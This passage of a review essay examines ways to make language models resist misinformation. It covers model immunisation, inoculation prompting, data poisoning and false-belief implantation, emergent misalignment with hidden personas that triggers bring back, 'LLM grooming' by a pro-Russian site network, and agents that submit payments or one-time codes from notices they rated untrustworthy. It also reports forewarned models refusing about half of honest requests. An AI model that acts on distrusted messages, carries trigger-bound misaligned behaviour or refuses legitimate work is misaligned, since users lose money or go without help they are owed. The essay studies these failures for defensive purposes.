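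If this also holds for the vaccine narrative, a model would be less likely to adopt the claim from the angry post about the boy than from a doctor's letter or the CDC's revised page.

Larger models accepted fewer fabrications on average. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45%, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Models fine-tuned on medical text did consistently worse than general ones, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

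Most of the fallacy prompts made models accept fewer fabrications. An appeal to popularity reduced acceptance to about one in eight, although appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments raised it. Every prompt contained misinformation, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, so a model that called every text false would have had a perfect score. The lower acceptance rates therefore don't show that models detect bad arguments, since the fallacies may only have made them more likely to reject any text. One model appeared to accept almost nothing because it did not answer in the required format.

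### How far the analogy goes

Model immunisation keeps two parts of a human inoculation, the example and the refutation. As with a technique-based video, the hope is that practice on some falsehoods will help with others. Raza and colleagues also plan "boosters", further rounds of training when new false stories appear.

Fine-tuning has no counterpart to the warning, which gives people a motive to resist. It only changes the model's parameters so that certain replies become more likely, and any resistance to a new claim depends on that change carrying over to it.

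The starting point also differs, because McGuire worked with beliefs his students had never heard attacked, while a model trained on the web has already read the vaccine narrative many times at full strength. Immunising the model is therefore closer to treating an infection than to preventing one. Raza and colleagues also do not weaken the claims, but rely on the label and the correction to make them harmless.

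The proposed "quarantine" rule requires developers to store the false claims separately, record where each came from, and never let the model retrieve one as a fact. This is sensible, but the separation ends when training starts, because the false claims and the truthful examples then change the same parameters.

### What Raza and colleagues did

The researchers collected 1,611 false claims that fact-checkers had examined. The political claims came from the LIAR dataset, the health claims from the website Health Feedback, and the science claims from Snopes and the news agency AFP. Each claim had a correction based on the fact-checkers' work. The researchers mixed these with 30,609 truthful examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, so that the false claims made up 5% of the examples.

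Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on this mixture minimises

L(θ) = −(1/N) · [Σ log π_θ(a|q) + Σ log π_θ(k|f)]

The first sum is over the truthful questions q and their answers a, the second is over the false claims f and their corrections k, and N is the total number of examples, 32,220. Raza and colleagues describe the objective as penalising a model that endorses a false claim. The formula does this indirectly, by raising the probability that the model replies with the correction, which leaves less probability for an endorsement.

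The four models tested had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and were released in 2023 or 2024. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. The rejection rate is the share of false claims that a model rejected, out of 200 that were not used in training.

| Model | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after | Rejection, before | Rejection, after |
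|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.2% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35.1% | 48.3% | 43.0% | 74.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 55.8% | 47.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 58.2% | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| Average | 40.1% | 52.5% | 45.8% | 76.0% |

A sample of 200 claims gives a margin of error of six or seven points, so a rise of 30 points is too large to be due to chance. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only half a point on average.

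The researchers then varied the dose for Mistral-7B.

| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA | Rejection | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Raza and colleagues recommend a dose of 5 to 10%. Doubling the dose from 10% to 20% raised rejection by 1.5 points and lowered the MMLU score by nearly two. The comparison is not entirely clean, because a 5% dose already uses all 1,611 claims. The higher doses must have involved repeated claims, additional claims or fewer truthful examples, and they do not specify which.

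To see whether the training carried over to other subjects, the researchers fine-tuned a model on health claims alone. The model rejected 84.2% of new false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. They take this as a sign that it had learned some patterns of misinformation as well as particular facts. They don't report the starting rate for each subject, but if the rate for politics was near the overall average of 46%, health training raised it by about 16 points. This would be the most valuable result in the paper for a developer worried about narratives that nobody has catalogued yet, provided that the model was responding to falsehood.

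### Better judgement or blanket rejection

A model that had learned to reject every claim would also do well on new false claims from any subject. The researchers did not measure how often the model rejects true claims, so they cannot rule this out. The table assumes that the average model rejected 10% of true claims before training, and shows what the rise in its rejection of false claims from 45.8% to 76.0% would then mean for d′, which measures how well a judge tells true claims from false ones.

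| | False claims rejected | True claims rejected (assumed) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8% | 10% | 1.18 |
| After, if true claims fare as before | 76.0% | 10% | 1.99 |
| After, if the model is only more suspicious | 76.0% | 32% | 1.17 |
| After, if it rejects half of all true claims | 76.0% | 50% | 0.71 |

The published results are compatible with every row.

Every claim in the training data is false, and the truthful examples are questions about a passage. A model could therefore reduce its loss by learning to answer questions and reject claims, without weighing any evidence. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that they train a way of responding rather than a true-or-false classifier, and they leave over-refusal to future work.

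The TruthfulQA scores are partly reassuring, because the test consists of questions, which a habit of rejecting claims would not directly help a model answer. But many of the correct answers contradict popular beliefs, so a general tendency to deny things could raise the score. MMLU tests knowledge and would probably not reveal this tendency.

Some of the improvement may also come from further training itself, not from the false claims. The dose table does not separate the two, because its 0% row is the original model rather than one fine-tuned on the 30,609 truthful examples alone. Still, the steady rise with dose suggests that the false claims contributed a good deal.

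A fairer test would be easy to build, because LIAR also contains statements that fact-checkers rated true, and a researcher could write matched pairs about vaccines. One pair could be the false claim "the measles vaccine causes autism" and the true claim "the measles vaccine can cause a fever." A model that rejects both would mislead a parent who asks about a child's fever after the injection. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, which examines illogical medical requests, likewise aims to tune models to reject flawed requests and still help with sound ones.

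### Whether the labels do the work

Raza and colleagues warn that without clear labels on the falsehoods, "immunization becomes poison". According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, a *Nature Medicine* study found that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harm. A 5% dose is 5,000 times that share, but of a much smaller body of text.

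The experiments do not test the warning, because they include no model trained on the same claims without the labels. They also include no model trained on the corrections alone. That comparison matters for the idea of inoculation because it would show whether a model benefits from seeing the falsehood or only from learning the fact.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models on unlabelled falsehoods for the opposite purpose. They wanted the models to believe the falsehoods, so that researchers could study how a model acts under a mistaken belief. They used an existing method called synthetic document fine-tuning. For each of 25 false facts, a language model wrote 10,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. An editing step then removed hedging and any allusion to the real fact, which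 is the kind of content Raza and colleagues would add. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on the documents for each fact.

They then looked for a sign of disbelief inside the models. Let h be the model's internal activation at a middle layer. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates it into the words towards which it pushes the output:

scores = U · norm(J · h)

The matrix J approximates how a change in h would change the final layer, norm is the model's rescaling step, and U is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each word. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model was writing about a fact.

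In the original model, these words came up much more strongly for a false fact than when the prompt contained no fact. In a fine-tuned model, they still did so for false facts it had not been trained on, but not for the one it had. Training on unlabelled assertions had apparently removed the internal signal that this claim was false. If the same happened with the vaccine narrative, nothing would prompt the model to correct the claim, and its explanations would defend it. The fine-tuned models did invent supporting detail for what they had learned.

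Sutradhar and Roger also tried to make one model believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by its fact between the markers. The original model acted on a new false fact as if it were its own knowledge in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The lens showed little disbelief in these cases either. The training also partly weakened the disbelief signal for false statements in the prompt but outside the markers.

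This result is encouraging for immunisation because it shows that a model can learn a general rule from a consistent marker in its training data, so it might well learn one from a "false" label. The worry is that it may learn to rely on the marker without checking the claim, and a real post carries no label. The confinement was also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At the rate the researchers chose, the model treated the false facts as true only when they stood between the markers. At two higher rates, it treated them as true without the markers too.

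None of these documents labelled a fact as false, so the experiment cannot show whether Raza and colleagues' labels would preserve the signal. Anyone with an immunised model could test this by applying the same lens to the claims in its training set. The lens also counts only certain words, so it could miss doubt that a model might represent in some other way.

Ordinary tests might not reveal the effects of training on mislabelled claims. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions and scored as well as before on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Raza and colleagues use. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they were harmful or expressed harmful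 attitudes. Similarly, if a dataset's false claims were mislabelled on one subject, perhaps because its compilers trusted the CDC's revised page, a model trained on it could pass ordinary tests but give misaligned answers when a user raises that subject.

### Asking for the behaviour in training

Van der Linden and Kyrychenko recommend inoculation prompting, which two teams described in October 2025 in papers whose titles both begin with that name. It is meant for developers whose models would learn something unwanted along with something useful from the training data. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, fine-tunes the model, and leaves the instruction out when people use it.

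*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the technique with correct answers to school mathematics problems, written in Spanish and in capitals. A model fine-tuned on these answers picks up both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

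Their explanation is that a model learns mainly from what surprises it. If p is the added instruction, x the question and y the reply, the training loss is

−log π_θ(y|p, x)

Training pushes up the score for the first word of the reply with a force of 1 − π, where π is the probability that the model already gives that word. If the model would begin a reply in Spanish 1% of the time, the force is 0.99. If the instruction raises that to 95%, the force is only 0.05, so the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish. The instruction does not mention capitals, so they remain unlikely and the model learns them.

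An experiment with invented names supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German, then fine-tuned it on German replies with the instruction "You are Alice". The instruction kept the German from spreading to another character, who spoke Spanish, but it failed in a model that had never learned about Alice.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In one, they trained a small model on answers that agreed with users who had correctly solved an arithmetic problem. This also taught the model to agree with users who were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this effect, but "respond as if" worked much less well. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against learning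 it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested.

In another task, closer to propaganda, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Most training instructions that asked for a mean or harassing reply made the model less abusive later, and another model judged its replies slightly more persuasive. That is a good result for a debating assistant, but a model that persuades without abuse would also be useful to a propagandist.

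Van der Linden and Kyrychenko expect more from the method than these experiments show. In passages quoted by HealthExec, they suggest that instructing a model to produce misinformation while fine-tuning it on false health claims "could increase the model's understanding" of misinformation and make it more likely to push back later. If Tan and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the instruction works by leaving the model with less to learn. That would limit the harm from data a developer wants for some other reason, but a collection of only false health claims offers little else worth learning, so it would be simpler not to train on it.

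Dubiński and colleagues ran the closest test of their idea by fine-tuning models on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. An instruction added during training described a model that gives obviously incorrect answers to trivia and is truthful about everything else. They then asked unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the training instruction was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time if another model had written the wrong answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them. With the other model's answers, even an instruction to answer trivia correctly could bring out the misalignment. A hospital that told such a model to be accurate about health might therefore trigger the behaviour it wanted to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues did not measure whether the training made a model better at rejecting false claims.

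### When the context comes back

The idea that context changes what a model learns predates inoculation prompting. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. As a control, they trained models on the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the educational request explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

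Later tests showed that the educational context had limited the problem without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that the models trained with the educational requests still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. Dubiński and colleagues added a note to ordinary questions saying that the user was preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. With this note, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but it almost never did so without the note. One answer to a question about gender roles said that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code almost never did.

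Suppose a developer trained a model on vaccine propaganda and added a classroom purpose to every request, hoping to preserve the model's general character. The model might behave well by default but retain a tendency to write propaganda. Mentioning a classroom could then trigger its worst behaviour, whether the user was a propagandist posing as a teacher or a real teacher.

An inoculated behaviour can return even when the original context isn't repeated word for word. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against a hidden persona based on Hitler by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to a specially formatted question. Inoculation reduced this to almost nothing in most runs when no instruction was present, but restoring the instruction raised it to nearly 100%. Telling the model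 never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculating instruction contained the persona much better.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains why some instructions revive the behaviour more strongly than others. The stronger instructions put the model into an internal state closer to its state during training, and this similarity predicts an instruction's effect better than similarity in wording does. A developer could use this similarity to search for dangerous prompts before release, but only with access to the model's activations.

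Both methods show that the context around a bad example can change what a model learns from it, which supports Raza and colleagues' insistence on labels. However, neither method teaches a model to explain anything. In the insecure-code and trivia experiments, the model still learns to write the insecure code or the wrong answer, and no example points out the fault.

Immunisation comes closer, because the model learns to write a correction. But a correction can be as short as "No, vaccines do not cause autism", which doesn't explain why the story of the boy is convincing. Raza and colleagues want future collections to mark patterns such as false presuppositions and invented citations, but they test only whether a model rejects a claim. To teach explanation, a developer could pair the post about the boy with a reply that corrects the claim and shows where the post's reasoning and evidence go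 wrong. The training set would also need honest posts, such as one from a parent whose child had a fever after the measles vaccine, paired with replies that make no corrections.

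## Whether a model that recognises deception acts on it

The training methods described so far change a model's parameters. But a chatbot with a search tool also writes from pages it has just fetched, and an assistant that manages someone's messages reads whatever strangers send, so a manipulative narrative can reach even a filtered model. The effect on the user then depends on whether the model recognises the deception and whether it acts differently as a result.

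### Articles aimed at chatbots

In February 2024, Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation campaigns, exposed a group of websites that copy and translate pro-Russian material. The part now known as the Pravda network only reposts Russian state media and Telegram channels, in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) argued that the network may exist to flood language models, a tactic the nonprofit called "LLM grooming". The sites seem badly suited to human readers, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The report gives two other possible motives: saturating the web so that people run into the content somewhere, and exploiting people's tendency to believe a claim that seems to come from several sources.

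The often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project counted what ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours in early 2025, then scaled up to the whole network. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of that sample. The sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which published more than all ten together, so the real total may be much higher. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) presented the estimate as a total for 2024 and said the articles were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but a count of published articles can't show that they were.

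The articles could reach a chatbot's answers if a web crawler collects them for pretraining or a search engine returns them when a user asks a question. Developers can filter pretraining data, and the filter behind *TildeOpen LLM* covered the Pravda network's domains, but such filtering doesn't affect what a search tool fetches later. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts.

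### Seeding or a shortage of better sources

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put 15 false claims from the network to ten chatbots. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to generate misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48% and did neither in 18%. When NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social in Ukraine, six of the ten repeated the story as fact, although there was no ban.

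About 150 of the 450 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 linked to an article from the network. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which could explain some of the gap, but many of the errors may still have come from elsewhere.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, four times each from two cities. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim, and 34 cited the Pravda network. Most of those 34 cautioned that the claim was unverified or connected it to a disinformation campaign, but about a third treated the network as one side of "conflicting reports". Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited the network, so an audit that counted only citations would have missed all 14.

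Prompt wording probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social rather than why he had, and included no requests designed to get around safeguards. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 came in reply to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none in reply to general ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its influence should have shown up on general questions too.

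This is reasonable evidence against wholesale grooming, but it doesn't separate seeding from voids as clearly as the title suggests. Five of the 13 questions used details found only in Pravda stories, so a search could return little else. Someone who invents an event also creates a topic that no reliable outlet has covered, and a network that republishes everything will fill many such gaps without targeting them. Neither study examined training data, so neither can show whether the articles changed any model's parameters.

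A later audit, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), deliberately targeted data voids, using questions based on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude Sonnet 5 reported the Russian defence ministry's claim and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral Large's eight answers to the question ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes.

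Both models repeated the contested claim in about 70% of their answers, but that figure includes answers like Claude's, which name the source and express doubt. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

Two more studies from 2026 used larger samples. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without saying where they came from, and 52% refuted them. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes the largest audit, which used 6,000 questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

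| Audit | Questions | Answers | Repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims, each also put as a leading question and a malign request | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70%, often with the source named |
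| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

These figures are compatible because current chatbots seldom repeat propaganda when asked an ordinary question about the war, but often do when asked about an obscure invented event. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, likewise found that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Greene and Shapiro found that a different chatbot did best on each measure, so a single ranking would mislead. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

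Many good sources cover the vaccine narrative, so the search tool finds them easily when a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism. But no reliable outlet has written about the invented university study in the post about the boy, so a search for it may find only pages that repeat the story.

The obvious way to suppress manipulative narratives at this stage is to block bad sources. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports a finding by Reporters Without Borders that most chatbots give users access to Russian state outlets sanctioned by the EU. But a chatbot can give access to an outlet without endorsing it, and a historian may need to know exactly what RT published. Blocking sources also may not stop a model from repeating their claims. When GDI's researchers gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers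 drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers agreeing with the claim was similar in the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34), although the sample is too small to rule out an effect. NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains and that its stories are also available from the outlets it copies.

### Distrusting a notice and obeying it

A chatbot gives readers most of what they need if it repeats a claim with a warning. But when an assistant can send money or submit forms, its doubts protect the user only if they affect its actions. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's doubts have this effect.

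They wrote 196 false notices from mostly fictional organisations and paired each with an honest one. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords, account details or payments, as ordinary scams do. The other 117, which the paper calls logistics notices, gave false information about schedules, places or procedures. A model read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked it to follow the notice's instructions, such as entering an account number and a one-time code on a website that would supposedly unlock a bank account. The model could submit forms, send payments, message contacts and add calendar events, all in simulation.

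An action counted as harmful only if the model issued a complete command containing the details that would cause the loss. Two people checked 60 of these decisions without seeing the automatic score, and their agreed verdict matched it in 56.

| Model | Harmful actions, no rating asked | Harmful actions, rating first | Harmful actions on notices rated 3 or lower | Honest requests completed, rating first |
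|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

The column for notices rated 3 or lower shows that the models carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests based on notices they had just called untrustworthy. Four of the five models were more likely to act on notices they rated higher. But among the logistics notices, the four open-weight models acted 93% to 99% of the time, and their ratings had no clear relation to what they did. Gemini refused every request for credentials or payment but carried out 48% of the logistics requests, even though it gave those notices an average rating of only 1.7. It seems to have responded more to the kind of action than to its own assessment of the notice.

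Asking for the rating also changed the behaviour. Without that question, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average, and 27 points more common for credentials and payments. Evaluations that first ask a model to assess a message will therefore make it look safer than it is in ordinary use, where no one asks for that assessment.

The results also held for real attacks. Kanaan and colleagues adapted 104 claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages to the same format. The open-weight models acted on 65% to 99% of the attacks they distrusted. Gemini acted on 5% of the text messages but 45% of the fact-checked claims, which look less like scams.

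### Whether the model should have refused

Some of these actions may not have been mistakes. The user had asked for them, and a model cannot verify whether a fictional office has really moved its deadline. Someone who asks an assistant to add an event to a calendar may reasonably expect it to add the event with a warning. The scoring treated actions the same whether or not they came with a warning, so the figures for logistics probably overstate the failure.

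That defence is weaker for credentials and payments, because a warning is little use after the model has given away a one-time code. The four open-weight models still acted on between 34% and 99% of these notices after rating them.

To test how much the harmful actions depended on the user's instruction, the researchers had the user forward the message, list the details an action would need, and ask the assistant to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. Gemini's rate fell from 28% to 1%, while Qwen3-14B still acted on 65% of the notices. Among notices rated 3 or lower, the average rate of harmful action across models fell from 67% to 27%. Obedience therefore explained much of the gap, but not all of it. The models also completed fewer honest requests when the user didn't tell them exactly what to do.

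Making the deception more obvious helped much less. The researchers added spelling mistakes, capital letters and urgent phrases to the notices but kept the requests the same. Ratings fell by almost a full point, but harmful actions fell by only about five percentage points. Models still acted on 65% of the rewritten notices they rated 1 or 2. Teaching a model to spot the signs of manipulation could therefore make it much better at judging notices with little effect on how it acts.

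Kanaan and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar gap, in which agents recognised a risk and took it anyway. The five models they tested are small or inexpensive, and none is among the strongest of 2026. The gap was much narrower for Gemini, which did best, but these results don't show how today's best agents would behave.

### A warning in the prompt

The easiest remedy to apply is a forewarning. This study used a 44-word warning that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees are a common means of fraud, that the model may be about to see one, and that it should verify any such claim independently before acting.

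The researchers compared it with two prebunks of about 200 words, which added misleading examples and refutations. One used examples written like news reports, and the other used notices that told the reader to do something, as the test items did. The control was an unrelated message of similar length. In another condition, the researchers only reminded the model of the rating it had given. The table shows the share of harmful requests carried out.

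| Model | Unrelated message | Forewarning | Prebunk, reports | Prebunk, instructions | Reminder of own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 53% | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 73% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% | 11% |

The forewarning clearly helped four of the five models, and neither prebunk beat it on any of them. This fits poorly with the analogy to human inoculation, in which the refuted example is supposed to provide much of the protection. An earlier, smaller experiment by the same team, using 20 notices written by the researchers, had a more promising result on one model. A short worked example cut Gemma-2-27B's harmful actions to 23%, compared with 44% for a forewarning and 77% for neither. But the example made no clear difference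 on Gemma-2-9B, and on Llama it did worse than the forewarning.

The quality of the examples may matter. In a separate test of ratings alone, examples taken from fact-checked falsehoods made Gemma-2-27B better at ranking honest items above misleading ones, while machine-generated examples made it worse. Annotators who checked 150 of the machine-generated items from that collection judged most of them true and none verifiably false, so they were poor examples of misinformation. Example quality can't explain the whole result, because the prebunk with instructions used notices of the same kind as the test and still did no better than the warning.

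All three messages made the models better at rating the honest notices above the false ones in the set of 196. Even Qwen3-14B improved, though its actions barely changed. An evaluation based on ratings would have counted each message as a success on every model.

The forewarning also made some models refuse honest work. Gemini's rate of harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of honest requests it completed fell from 89% to 48%. Llama's completion rate for honest requests fell from 96% to 78%, and the other three models' rates fell by 0 to 7 percentage points.

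The measure of discrimination used for human judges, d′, can be applied here by counting a failure to act on a notice as flagging it. For Gemini, the share of false notices flagged rises from 71% to 93%, and the share of honest ones from 11% to 52%, so d′ falls from about 1.8 to 1.4. Gemini becomes more reluctant to act on both kinds of notice, but no better at choosing which to act on.

Whether the forewarning is worthwhile depends on how common false notices are. If one notice in 20 were false and Gemini behaved as it did in the test, then for every 2,000 notices the forewarning would prevent 22 harmful actions and leave 779 honest tasks undone, or about 35 for each harm prevented. A bank might accept that ratio for large payments, but few people would accept it for their calendars. The test may overstate the number of honest tasks left undone, because the forewarning included an instruction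 to verify claims first and none of the model's four tools could look anything up. An assistant that could check the organisation's website, or ask the user and wait for an answer, might finish many of those tasks.

### Training on actions

Fine-tuning had a larger effect than any of the messages. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal to act, and 249 honest ones, each paired with the correct action. They gave control models the same amount of training on honest requests alone, to separate the effect of the false notices from that of further training. They trained each version three times and tested it on the real attacks, which came from different sources than the training notices.

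| Model and test | Harmful: untrained | Harmful: honest examples only | Harmful: both kinds | Honest completed: untrained | Honest completed: both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 78% | 97% | 27% | 98% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92% | 98% | 71% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 87% | 99% | 16% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 94% | 99% | 44% | 98% | 99% |

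When the rating came first, harmful actions on real attacks fell to 27% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. Llama stayed nearly as useful as before, but Gemma stopped completing about one in seven honest requests. Adding a prebunk to the trained models cut harmful actions to 13% and 7%, but they completed only about three quarters of honest requests. The researchers advise against the combination.

In the control models, training on honest tasks alone made both models more willing to carry out harmful tasks. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant only to do its job well may therefore remove some of its caution, even if the training data contains no harmful examples.

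The training protected the models less when nobody asked for a rating, which is how people normally use an assistant. Gemma still acted on 44% of the attacks and Llama on 71%, and Llama's results varied so much between training runs that its improvement over the control could be due to chance. The training examples contained no rating question, so the models did not simply learn from them to depend on one. Perhaps the question raises a doubt that training taught the models to act on, and the doubt often doesn't arise without it. Asking for a rating also made Gemma decline more honest requests, so part of the question's effect is to make the model more cautious in general.

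The study has other limits. Training and testing used the same four tools, and nobody measured the models' general abilities afterwards or tried attacks adapted to the defence. How long the protection would survive further training is also unknown.

### Tying the explanation to the action

For every false notice in the training set, the target response was to take no action and write one fixed sentence saying that the message shows signs of being false or a scam. The models learned to decline, but not to say which signs the message showed. Model immunisation, by contrast, trains a model to correct a false claim but not to act differently afterwards.

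A developer who wants a model to recognise deception and act on it has to put both into each training example. Suppose a parent's assistant receives a message saying that a clinic has suspended measles vaccinations after a rise in autism, and that parents should cancel their appointments. The parent asks the assistant to cancel. A good target reply would say that the clinic has not confirmed the message and that the evidence shows no link with autism, and would leave the appointment in place until the parent has read the reply and decided. The matching honest example could be a real notice that the clinic has moved the appointment to Thursday, with a target reply that updates the calendar without a lecture. Tests should score the replies to both messages in each pair, and should include conversations in which nobody asks the model what it thinks of the message.

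All of this evidence concerns scams and false notices, which differ from political narratives. Kanaan and colleagues estimate that only about 2% of the claims that fact-checkers rate false include a request for the reader to do something specific. Most narratives are meant only to be believed, so an assistant is more likely to repeat one in its writing than to make a payment because of it. The nearest equivalent to a harmful payment would be a newsletter item that the model based on a post it had just called misleading.

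The right response is also harder to define there. A user may have good reasons to want a summary of a post that the model distrusts, and a refusal would fail a historian or teacher with such reasons. An evaluator could instead ask the model to assess a post, ask in the next message for a summary to send to other parents, and check whether the summary includes the doubts the model raised in its assessment.

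## What AI persuasion studies imply for each approach

If an assistant writes a newsletter item from a misleading post, the harm depends largely on whether readers believe it. Since 2024, several large experiments have measured how much a conversation with a language model changes people's beliefs, with the model arguing for a false belief in some and against one in others. They show both what a propagandist could gain from a model and what a model needs to talk someone out of a narrative.

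### What makes a model persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to win them over to one side, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. A control group had no such conversation. Averaged over all the set-ups, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points.

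A conversation with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, moved opinion by 10.5 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved it by 6.9. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, ten times as much computation in pretraining added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4. Post-training (all training after pretraining) and the wording of the instructions had larger effects, raising persuasion by up to 51% and 27% respectively.

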